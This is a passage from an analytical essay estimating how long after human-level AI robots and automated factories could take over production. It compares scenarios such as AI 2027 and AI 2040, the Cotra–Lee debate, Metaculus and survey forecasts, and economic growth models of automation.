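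This is a reasonable answer to a general complaint about bottlenecks, but it assumes that every stage of the work speeds up together. If some stages can't be shortened, the whole expansion can go five times as fast only if those stages took up at most a fifth of the original time, even if everything else took no time at all. Pouring concrete, casting metal and installing machines may well take up more than that. Musk's record is weak evidence here because a single company can buy from existing suppliers, while an economy-wide conversion has to expand the suppliers too.

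The fastest Chinese factories take six to nine months to build. If AI could only halve that time, each round of building would last three to four and a half months. Robot makers might have to wait for new gear plants, and gear plants for new machine-tool plants. Three rounds in a row would then take 9 to 14 months, which would take up most or all of 2028.

Money would be a smaller obstacle at first. At Davidson and Hadshar's price of $100,000 each, 12 million robots a year would cost $1.2 trillion, less than twice what the four largest American technology companies plan to spend in 2026. But giving each robot as much equipment as an American factory worker has would raise the cost to $6.2 trillion a year, about a fifth of American GDP, while Binder thinks the old economy could supply about 13%. The spending is still possible because the scenario spreads it over two countries and early robots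 could work night shifts in existing plants, but it would require investment on a wartime scale.

### How the authors' dates have moved

Since the scenario came out, its authors have revised their forecast dates for AI several times. Eli Lifland, who wrote much of the scenario with Kokotajlo, described both their views in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. This podcast interview was published in August 2026 but recorded earlier, while the team was still writing its next scenario. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise a more recent interview with Kokotajlo, recorded at the end of July.

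| When stated | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Human-level AI | 2028 |
| 80,000 Hours interview | Kokotajlo | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| AXRP interview | Kokotajlo | AI better than top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| AXRP interview | Lifland | The same | 2035, perhaps 2034 |
| AXRP interview | Lifland | Superintelligence | 2036 |
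| July 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI does all AI research and development | end of 2028 |

Kokotajlo first delayed his date by two years. He attributed the change mainly to a better model of AI progress, and also to two findings from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. One was that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete had followed a fairly steady trend. The other was that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in a trial, though they believed they were working faster. Lifland told AXRP that newer models and the growth of Anthropic's revenue might lead him to move his own dates earlier again.

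Kokotajlo's date seems to have moved earlier since then. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave 2029 as Kokotajlo's median for AI that fully automates coding. By July 2026, Kokotajlo expected the harder step of automating all AI research by the end of 2028.

Lifland also now expects AI to advance more slowly. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. His median for that step is now two years, and he gives a roughly one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. Slower AI progress delays the robot economy even if expectations about robots stay the same.

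The robot part of the scenario shows much less sign of change. Lifland repeated the story's sequence, in which AI directs people to build robots and the robots then build factories, and he said robot doubling times are hard to predict exactly. In the story, production reaches a million robots a month at the end of 2028, a year after superintelligence. If that gap stays the same, Lifland's median for superintelligence moves the milestone to about 2037. The shift is much smaller for Kokotajlo. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027, one to two years before the milestone. With the same gap, his July 2026 median would put the milestone between late 2029 and late 2030.

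Adding a gap to a median date gives only a rough estimate. Lifland's medians for automated coding and for AI better than top experts were three years apart, but his median for the time between the two was only about 15 months. His estimates of the coding date and of the gap both allow for very long delays, so the median of their total is later than the sum of their medians. The same would apply to an uncertain AI date combined with an uncertain delay before robots, so the start date would probably be later than simple addition suggests.

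### Growth with a speed limit

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's second big scenario, came out in 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group puts the chance of something like this happening at 5% to 20%.

Economic growth in the plan is still extraordinary. World output grows by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, which is a doubling every 13 or 14 months, and countries cap growth at one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid work. A footnote that one reader quoted gives the total for the 2030s as a roughly 200-fold rise in world GDP. (It literally reads "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader took to be a slip.)

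These figures fit together only if the boom starts early. Two years at 85% followed by six at the cap give

$$1.85^2 \times 2^6 \approx 219$$

so growth would have to stay close to the limit from 2032 onwards to reach 200-fold by the end of the decade.

The cap of one doubling a year would be pointless if the group expected an unrestrained robot economy to grow more slowly than that. The footnote also mentions severe limits on robot production, without which GDP would grow more. The group therefore seems to believe in a rapid build-out at least as strongly as it did in 2025, when it put the zones' own doubling time at about a year.

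The delay is quite different, however, because the boom in AI 2040 starts before AI reaches the level of top human experts. The plan pauses AI at that level in the mid-2030s, and by then output has already been growing at 85% a year for some time. In AI 2027, one company keeps its best AI for its own research until it has superintelligence. In AI 2040, many companies and countries spread weaker AI through the economy, so physical production can speed up sooner. Some of the early growth may also come from automated office work, which raises GDP without any robots.

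### Slower robots

*Android Dreams* is a scenario about the robotics industry. Its fictional leading company, Waytek, starts with jobs such as sorting packages in warehouses and has more than 100,000 robots in use by 2030. In *AI 2027*, factories make about that many robots every three days at the end of 2028.

The two scenarios differ on what limits the spread of robots. Waytek can grow only as fast as it collects data and fits its machines into its customers' operations, and that integration takes as long as solving the AI problem. Kokotajlo expects the limit to be the number of robots that factories could make, because a superintelligence, by his definition, would learn a new task from as little experience as a person needs.

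The evidence so far fits *Android Dreams* better, since few of the humanoids sold do factory work. It doesn't refute Kokotajlo's forecast, which depends on superintelligence controlling the robots, and that hasn't happened yet. But it suggests that without superintelligence, a lack of useful work for robots will limit their makers before production capacity does.

In *Android Dreams*, robot costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, so they halve after about three doublings. China's manufacturers gain the most from this because they supply the hardware to Waytek and its imitators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same 20% rate, based on solar panels.

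| Scenario | AI date | First mass robot output | Robots | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, racing ending | Superintelligence, December 2027 | 2028 | 12 million a year at the end of 2028 | Under a year with outside trade, about a year without |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Superintelligence, April 2028 | Conversion of car plants from February 2028 | 12 million a year projected by mid-2028 | Same reasoning |
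| *AI 2040* | Better than top experts, mid-2030s; superintelligence, 2040 | By 2032–33, judging from GDP | Limited by treaty | 13 to 14 months in 2032–33, then at least 12 |
| *Android Dreams* | – | By 2030 | Over 100,000 in use at the leading company | – |

### Whether the steps fit together

Writing out a scenario month by month makes inconsistencies easier to find, and AI 2027 has at least one. By late 2029, people in the story realise that they are obsolete, and apart from a few niche industries their jobs have become a charade. But if robot output were 12 million a year at the end of 2028 and doubled over the following year, there would be about 20 million of the new robots at the end of 2029, enough to replace about 80 million workers at Binder's ratio. Even at the faster pace of one doubling every seven and a half months, there would be only about 25 million.

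If each robot did the work of four people, replacing two billion people by then would take about 500 million robots, and output would have to double every six or seven weeks throughout 2029. The scenario could still be feasible if a typical robot did far more work than that, as a large mining robot might, or if the robot economy sped up towards Kokotajlo's upper bound much sooner than the appendix implies. It could also be feasible if the robots only had to keep their own zones running. That might take tens of millions of machines, so the AI in the scenario could survive without people well before it could replace them all.

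Political steps are harder to check with arithmetic. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* covers a longer period. One commenter argued that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would have replaced the American government by then, because they would control the robots and had not been nationalised. Another said that politicians are good at spotting threats to their power, and that several companies would be competing with each other while there would be only one government. The dispute also matters for dates, because a government that feared the companies could refuse the land, permits and waivers that a robot build-out needs.

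A scenario can be consistent and still be unlikely. Suppose that the robot part of AI 2027 needs five steps: superintelligence in 2027, two governments willing to waive their rules, car plants converted within months, suppliers that keep pace, and owners who reinvest most of the output. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 17% chance. These figures are invented, but any scenario becomes less likely with each uncertain step it adds. Lifland told AXRP that the team had accepted this because a vaguer scenario, though more likely to be right, would be less useful.

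He also described the opposite mistake, which is to always choose the most likely next step. A writer who did this would leave out an event with a 3% chance each month, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. A scenario without wars, blockades or crashes is therefore not neutral, and most such events would slow a build-out that depends on Chinese parts and Taiwanese chips.

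The calendar dates are even less firm. Kokotajlo's median was close to 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication it had moved to 2028, but the team kept the original date because changing the whole story would have taken a lot of work and they still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Kokotajlo later told 80,000 Hours that he put 80% to 90% of his probability within about the next ten years and the rest much later. A single dated story can't show that range, and the two endings don't widen the range it covers, because both use the same appendix for the growth of the robot economy.

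Some of the scenario's smaller claims can be tested soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that by 2027 several technology companies will have built large fleets of robots and the factories to make them, giving AI far more data to learn from. Chinese manufacturers are already building such fleets, and some of the robots do little except collect training data.

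## Expert and crowd judgement on the delay after human-level AI

Few people have directly estimated the delay between human-level AI and the full automation of manufacturing. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation from January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill ask why the industrial explosion gets about 1% as much attention as the intelligence explosion. They also consider whether an authoritarian government could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. This would require a delay long enough for that government to catch up.

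Most of the evidence therefore comes from subtracting a forecast date for AI from a forecast date for something that robots or automated factories will do.

### An AI population that could survive without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines the strictest milestone for the end of the delay. It is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, robots, mines and power stations that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died.

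Such a population would first have to maintain its power plants and data centres. It could add copies for a while by making its software more efficient. After that it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036.

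Cotra's definition depends on what robots actually do, so an AI that could run a power station doesn't count while people still run it. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold back adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and they could take over the work of suppliers who lag behind. This is the closest she comes to stating a delay, but she counts it from when machines can already do every step, including the physical ones. Her estimate also seems optimistic for mines and power stations, which governments regulate far more tightly than software.

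Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks Cotra's forecast is much too early. The two debated it in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, gave a median estimate of 50 years, and thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee had also written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but that it would not have enough bodies. If those abilities arrived in ten years, his median would imply a delay of about 40 years. Cotra expects a much shorter delay, partly because companies are automating factories and software at the same time, so much of the physical work would be under way before AI reached human level.

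### Whether the clock has started

Lee also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype of a robot with human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. Subtracting that from his median of 50 years leaves 30 to 40 years before anyone builds the prototype, so most of the delay he expects is the time needed to develop a good enough robot.

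His estimate of 10 to 20 years is not especially slow. If output doubled every year from the roughly 16,000 humanoids built in 2025, the total ever built would pass 100 million in 2037 and a billion at the end of 2040, 11 to 14 years from now. Subtracting worn-out robots would change these dates only a little, because more than half of all the robots ever built would always be less than a year old.

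Cotra asked Lee whether people should extrapolate once robots with good enough bodies were doubling every year, as they do for solar panels. He accepted that manufacturing growth is very predictable once it has started. She concluded that they disagree about whether today's humanoids count as the beginning of the trend. If they do, ordinary growth with a little acceleration gives a date close to hers; otherwise, the trend's starting date is unknown.

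### Hands, repairs and brains

One of Lee's two reasons for thinking that today's humanoids don't count is that human hands are hard to replicate. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly a matter of physics, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, and human hands have a great many touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors good enough even to record the training data. She added that others expect different sensors to make up for this, as lidar does for self-driving cars.

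Lee's other reason is durability. A person can work for decades, while a robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A robot that went back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying.

This objection holds if a robot's work is worth less than its repairs. Suppose a robot breaks down every week and each repair uses $500 of parts, which comes to $26,000 a year. In the payback calculations for robots, a machine does roughly $250,000 of work a year, so its owner could easily afford the repairs. But a robot that works a single shift at 30% of the productivity of someone paid $40,000 does only $12,000 of work a year, and its owner would lose money on repairs alone. Better software would help even if the elbow motor stayed the same, because the robot would do more work and the value of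 that work could cover more repairs.

Cotra thinks that robots' brains are further behind than their bodies, as she believes they were with self-driving cars. Epoch AI's 2026 review of robot abilities supports her view. Most demonstrations use robots that engineers have tuned for particular tasks in particular places, and the review identifies the failure to transfer skills to new settings as the main bottleneck. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but the review doesn't count speed as the main obstacle to using them because they can work 20 hours a day. That argument is persuasive for the fastest of these robots. A robot three times slower than a person would do 6.7 hours of human work in a 20-hour day, but one ten times slower would do only two.

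Lee's examples are mostly about what happens after a robot's software works. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere, which he blames on some mix of reliability, human maintenance work and thin profit margins. Waymo now has working self-driving software but will still need years to replace most taxis. Both cases are good evidence that physical products spread slowly, but in both a company had to win over customers one city or campus at a time. A chip-maker automating its own plant would face fewer of those obstacles.

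### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee also asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working and have never written them down. AI systems would have to acquire the same unwritten knowledge.

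Cotra answered that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out much of it themselves by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Her first answer seems stronger. In Lee's thought experiment, the workers disappear before anyone can learn from them, whereas a company that automated gradually would still have its experts on hand. His point therefore matters more for a sudden loss of the workforce than for the ordinary delay after human-level AI.

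Lee then questioned the profit motive. Replacing the workers at a chip plant would save thousands of salaries, but he wasn't sure that the plant would run dramatically faster. Cotra replied that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, so the gain would come from building more plants. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he suspected that their routine tasks were mostly automated already and that the plants were short of specialists who could fix a machine on the night shift.

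Collier raised a harder case for Cotra, the many small suppliers upstream of chip-making, where nobody has much incentive to train a specialised AI. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover these suppliers, just as a single type of AI model learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. Her forecast therefore depends on robots that are general in the way chatbots are, and Epoch AI's review suggests robots are not yet that general.

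She also sees a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She thinks nobody can safely give this a very low probability. Lee doubts that it would happen quickly. He compares the human body to a bird, which aircraft builders still can't reproduce even though planes outperform birds in other ways. A finger heals after a cut, for example, and ordinary manufacturing has nothing equivalent.

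### The last one per cent

For most tasks, Lee expects companies to use cheap specialised machines and hire people for the rest. A robot bolted to the floor does 95% to 99% of the job, and someone carries parts to it or fixes it when it breaks. These workers would have to be spread across the world, since a mine in Chile would need its workers there. Lee thinks an AI-run society would need tens of millions of human workers, while Cotra thinks it might need only thousands alongside millions of robots.

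This kind of economy would never be self-sufficient, but it could still grow very fast. Binder's argument about leftover tasks implies that automating 99% of the work could let production grow up to a hundredfold before labour ran short. Lee's 50 years is therefore a poor estimate of when he would expect robot-driven growth to begin. He describes companies automating almost all of a job and then "scaling up production with the whole system", which is close to the early stage of an industrial explosion.

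Lee also accepts that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost. Davidson and Hadshar also expect a phase of AI-directed labour, but a much shorter one. Lee hopes that the people involved would refuse.

### Evidence that would change their minds

Cotra would track two trends over the next two or three years, the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids produced. She would move her dates later if general-purpose robot control stagnated. She would also like someone to map the whole supply chain for AI and count how many people it needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today, and the count should shrink if her dates are right.

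Lee considers humanoids a "canary in the coal mine" and would watch their number, their abilities, and above all their cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people would keep an essential role. A rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids would persuade him that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

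Humanoid shipments roughly quadrupled in the first half of 2026, so by the simplest version of Lee's test, he should already be moving his dates earlier. But only about a fifth of those robots went to factories and warehouses, and there seems to be no independent data on their repair costs. Cotra's proposed count of the people AI still needs would be more informative than shipments or the robots' hands, and a research team could produce it without new technology.

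### Two dates on Metaculus

Metaculus has had a question on "weakly general AI" since Anthony (2020) posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A system can meet its criteria by passing a conversation test and some narrow tasks, none of which needs a body. Metaculus has a separate, more demanding question on the "first general AI system". Manifold, a play-money betting site, has a copy of it with the same criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must reliably pass a two-hour test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to tell it from a person. It must also answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems and, given suitable hardware, assemble a 1:8 scale model car from written instructions.

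The gap between the two dates is therefore partly a robotics delay. It overstates that delay because it also includes the time needed for the harder conversation and knowledge tests. But the robotics test requires only one demonstration with the model car, which is far short of automating factories.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI (median) | First general AI system (median) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
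| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The forecast for the later date has changed a lot. In 2020 the median was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which also criticises the definition. Between June and October 2026 it came forward by more than two years, while the date for weakly general AI came forward by nine months. The October forecast still has a wide spread, with the middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036. Manifold's expected date is later than the median, at 2036, probably because an average gives more weight to the chance of a very late arrival.

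Metaculus forecasters also give a median estimate of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Added to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the system that can assemble a model car. A year earlier, the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before the model car. The comparison is rough, because medians don't add exactly and only 357 people answered the question on superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the simplest explanation is that forecasters expect robotics, along with the conditions attached to the conversation test, to delay the model-car system even after AI can do the hardest thinking.

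### The robotics questions

Denain and Rivière released a set of Metaculus questions about what robots will be able to do alongside their study of robot production. These questions have far fewer forecasters, but each describes a job that a robot must do unaided. The last column of the table below gives the time from the October median for weakly general AI.

| Milestone | Median date | Forecasters | Time after weakly general AI |
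|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on sale can build IKEA furniture | November 2029 | 32 | 2 years 3 months |
| Robots on sale can build a personal computer | February 2030 | 23 | 2 years 5 months |
| First general AI system, including the model car | November 2030 | about 1,900 | 3 years 2 months |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house | August 2032 | 16 | 4 years 11 months |

On these figures, Metaculus forecasters expect a gap of up to five years between the first AI that thinks at a human level and robots that can build a house on their own. Full automation of manufacturing would come later still, because enough robots would first have to be made.

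Faster AI progress doesn't always shorten the expected delay. In June, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, 26 months after the date then expected for weakly general AI. By October both dates had moved earlier, but the AI date had moved further, so the gap had grown to 29 months. Forecasters seem to think that AI progress brings capable robots sooner, but by less than a month for each month that AI arrives sooner.

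Forecasters are less worried about price. In July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new* gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. That threshold is a third below the $30,000 Binder assumes. Such a robot would meet several of Cotra's conditions, but the forecast doesn't establish how well it would work or how often it would break.

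Metaculus forecasts for the world five years after AGI imply a longer delay. The median forecast is that world GDP will then be growing 7.4% a year, which would double output in a little under ten years, and the upper quartile is 11.6%. The slowest version of Binder's automated economy, in which owners put only a fifth of output into new capacity, would grow about 12% a year. The forecasters therefore see roughly a three-in-four chance that growth will still be slower than that. They also expect about 40% of American adults to have jobs, compared with about 60% now.

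They either expect the delay to exceed five years or don't believe that full automation will follow at all. They might also expect GDP to miss much of the growth in physical output, as Binder does. These forecasts are weak, because only 35 people answered the question on growth and 28 the one on jobs, and nobody will be able to score the answers for years. But they show that people who expect AGI around 2030 don't necessarily expect an industrial explosion by 2035.

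### Surveys, and the effect of wording

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and skilled forecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), the institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a human. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050.

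The definition leaves out physical work, so the delay would begin in 2050, and any time needed for robots would come after that. Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI population, including its own mines, 14 years before the median expert on this panel expects AI to master desk work. The length of the delay matters little compared with this disagreement about AI.

The panel's date is probably too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from early 2025 with what happened over the next 18 months. Skilled forecasters and the public expected the slowest progress. AI experts expected faster progress, but still too little, and only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. These forecasts were about AI, however, and Lee's experience with delivery robots and taxis suggests that forecasts for machines that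 move tend to be too early.

Another survey appears to give a very long delay. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The survey also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The gap is 69 years, down from 104 years in the previous year's survey.

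An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that was better at every task should be able to do every occupation too. The 69-year gap can't be extra time for automating physical work, because "every task" already includes physical tasks. It also can't be time for companies to adopt the machines, because AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

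The wording of the questions is the most likely cause of the gap between the two dates. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers considered specific jobs such as truck driver and surgeon and tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will think of particular obstacles that are easy to overlook when the question is about "every task". The two dates are better read as the same people's answers to nearly the same question, framed differently, and the gap between them is a measure of how uncertain those answers are.

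A loose definition of AGI can also make the forecast delay look too long. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel whose members expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years, yet thought it would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. Taken literally, their forecasts implied a delay of over ten years between expert-level AI and a fall in employment. When she pressed them, they switched to a much weaker definition of AGI and suggested it more or less existed already.

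Investors and robot makers have commercial reasons to prefer early dates. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 but, as Jason Lee points out, doesn't define it. Two of the ten predictions in the previous edition came true in full. The robot maker UBTech's target of 80% of a worker's productivity by 2027 would have its machines nearly matching people at moving boxes around the time Metaculus forecasters expect weakly general AI, which implies essentially no delay for that kind of work.

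### The range of delays

| Source | Counted from | Counted to | Delay | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI and robots can do every step of AI production | They are doing it | Up to about 2 years | Her own written estimate |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Robots build furniture, then a small house | 2 to 5 years | Difference between medians of separate questions |
| Metaculus | AGI | World growth above 11.6% a year | More than 5 years, with 75% probability | Inferred from a question about growth |
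| Timothy Lee | A robot prototype with human abilities | 100 million to a billion robots | 10 to 20 years | His spoken estimate |
| Timothy Lee | AI has the cognitive abilities, if that takes 10 years | Self-sufficient AI | About 40 years | Difference between his medians and that assumption |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better at every task | Machines better at every occupation | 69 years | Difference between two framings |

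The delays in the table differ largely because they have different end points. The short ones end when a capable robot first succeeds, and most of the long ones end when robots have spread through an economy. If robots could build a small house in August 2032, and if Lee's 10 to 20 years of scaling up began then, widespread automation would arrive between 2042 and 2052, or 15 to 25 years after weakly general AI. This estimate combines forecasts from people who might reject each other's assumptions. It also leaves out any help from AI in designing the factories, which is the main reason Cotra and *AI 2027* forecast a much shorter wait.

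The delay also depends on when AI arrives, and many forecasters brought their AI dates forward in November 2026 after a report from METR, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks there is a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI able to do all AI research or every digital task will arrive in 2027. The Metaculus robot medians date from October, before these revisions. If they stay the same while the AI dates move earlier, the implied delay will lengthen without anyone becoming more pessimistic about robots.

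## Economic growth models of automation

Metaculus forecasters expect the world economy to be growing about 7% a year five years after AGI. Growth economists have published models in which growth stays between 2% and 3% for half a century, and others in which income becomes infinite before 2060. These models share much of their structure and differ mainly in whether people still have to do some of the work, and for how long.

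### Why the slowest task sets the limit

Suppose a workshop makes furniture to order, and every piece takes a day of design and a day of carpentry. If software makes the designers a hundred times faster, the shop sells the same amount of furniture as before, because the carpenters were already working at full capacity.

Real businesses have some room to trade one task for another, and economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, tasks have to go together in fixed proportions, as in the workshop. Below one, every task is essential, so output stays finite even if all the other tasks become free. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If two equally important tasks produce amounts $a$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity, total output is

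$$Y = \left(\frac{a^{-r} + b^{-r}}{2}\right)^{-1/r}, \qquad r = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $r$ is 1. If design and carpentry both start at 1, and design rises to 100 while carpentry stays at 1, output is 2 / (0.01 + 1) = 1.98.

| Elasticity | Output when design rises 100-fold | Output when design is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
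| 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | unlimited |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, going from a hundredfold improvement in the shop's other tasks to an infinite one adds only 1% to output. Growth then depends on carpentry alone, so if carpenters get 0.5% better each year, the shop's output eventually grows 0.5% a year too.

The table assumes that every worker stays in the same job. If half the staff were designers and all of them retrained as carpenters, the amount of carpentry would double and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. This gain happens only once, but it can be large.

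Computing is the best evidence that the elasticity for the economy as a whole is below one. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that he carries about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as people did in the early 1970s. Yet information technology accounts for only a few per cent of American value added. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

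### Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration

Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), give the most detailed slow forecast in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so the benefit comes after the switch, as productivity on that task starts to grow at the machines' pace. Automation also speeds up research, which improves the machines further.

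To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had taken over, and its answers rise from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Combining these with national accounts, they infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. One of their simulations continues the private-business pattern, and the other assumes that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

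| Version | Elasticity | Past pattern continues: income above trend in 2060 | All industries like computing: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 19% | – |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | 13% | nearly 10% |
| Jones's slides, May 2026 | not given | 15% | 13% |

The January version also put output just 4% above trend in 2040, and it included a warning that its numbers were likely to change. The result based on past patterns has changed little since then. In the March version, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, even though machines keep taking over more tasks.

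That steadiness could be misleading, because all the versions rely on the same kind of ChatGPT estimate, which Jones and Tonetti called the "weak link" of the January draft. They found that if automation had actually been half as fast as estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 in private business, and from 9.5 to 2.0 in computing. If automation had been faster than estimated, the forecast growth would presumably be faster too.

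The fast case is much closer to an industrial explosion. Growth of 13% a year doubles output in under six years, about the pace of Binder's automated economy when its owners reinvest only a fifth of output, the investment rate that Jones and Tonetti also assume. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, a pace the American economy has not sustained, so its dates are better read as years after a break in growth that has yet to happen.

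Jones and Tonetti also run each case with three endings: machines take over every task, leave 3% to people forever, or get ever closer to full automation without reaching it. In the past-pattern case, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Growth statistics therefore can't show whether an economy is heading for an explosion or for permanent growth of 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Data on which tasks still need people would be more useful.

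They also calculate that if AI did all cognitive work, worth about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, output would rise by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. The calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, so it leaves out office workers moving into manual jobs and the building of more machines. It is therefore a poor guide to what would follow human-level AI. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain from AI-directed workers comes from improving the manual tasks whose output this formula holds fixed.

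### An example with an 80-year gap

Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over tasks roughly in order of difficulty, and they don't treat physical work separately. Marc Bara does in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, which adapts a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. The 80-year gap in his example isn't a forecast, and he describes the parameters behind it as rough estimates.

Computing power starts at $Q_0$ and grows at a rate $g$. It can replace all the labour in a task when it reaches the number of human hours $L$ times the computation $\alpha$ that stands in for one hour, which happens after

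$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(\frac{\alpha L}{Q_0}\right)$$

years. Bara sets $g$ at 0.2, $L$ at a billion hours a year and $Q_0$ at $10^{22}$ operations a year. He sets $\alpha$ at $10^{14}$ for cognitive work and $10^{21}$ for physical work. The logarithms are those of 10 and of 100 million, which give 11.5 and 92 years. Because $L$ and $Q_0$ cancel out, the gap depends only on $g$ and the ratio between the two values of $\alpha$.

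Bara's own evidence is consistent with a much smaller ratio. He cites $10^{11}$ to $10^{13}$ operations for reasoning tasks and $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ for skilled movement, so the ratio could be anywhere from a hundred to ten million. The example uses the top of that range. A ratio of a hundred would shorten the gap to 23 years, or to under seven if computing power doubled every year.

The dates are even less reliable than the gap. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at $10^{22}$ operations per second, but his example starts from $10^{22}$ per year, about 30 million times less. If the example used the per-second figure and nothing else changed, machines could do all the physical work in less than six years, and computers would have passed the cognitive threshold decades ago. But a billion hours is the work of only 500,000 people. Using the world's several billion workers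 instead would delay both dates by more than 40 years.

Output in Bara's example still grows quickly between the two dates, at about 10% a year, or half the growth rate of computing power, with the same people doing all the manual work. It keeps growing because Bara assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between the two kinds of work. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would soon hit a ceiling.

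### Machines that make machines

The fast results come from models in which machines can do everything needed to make more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review this literature. In the simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes and output is

$$Y = AK + BL$$

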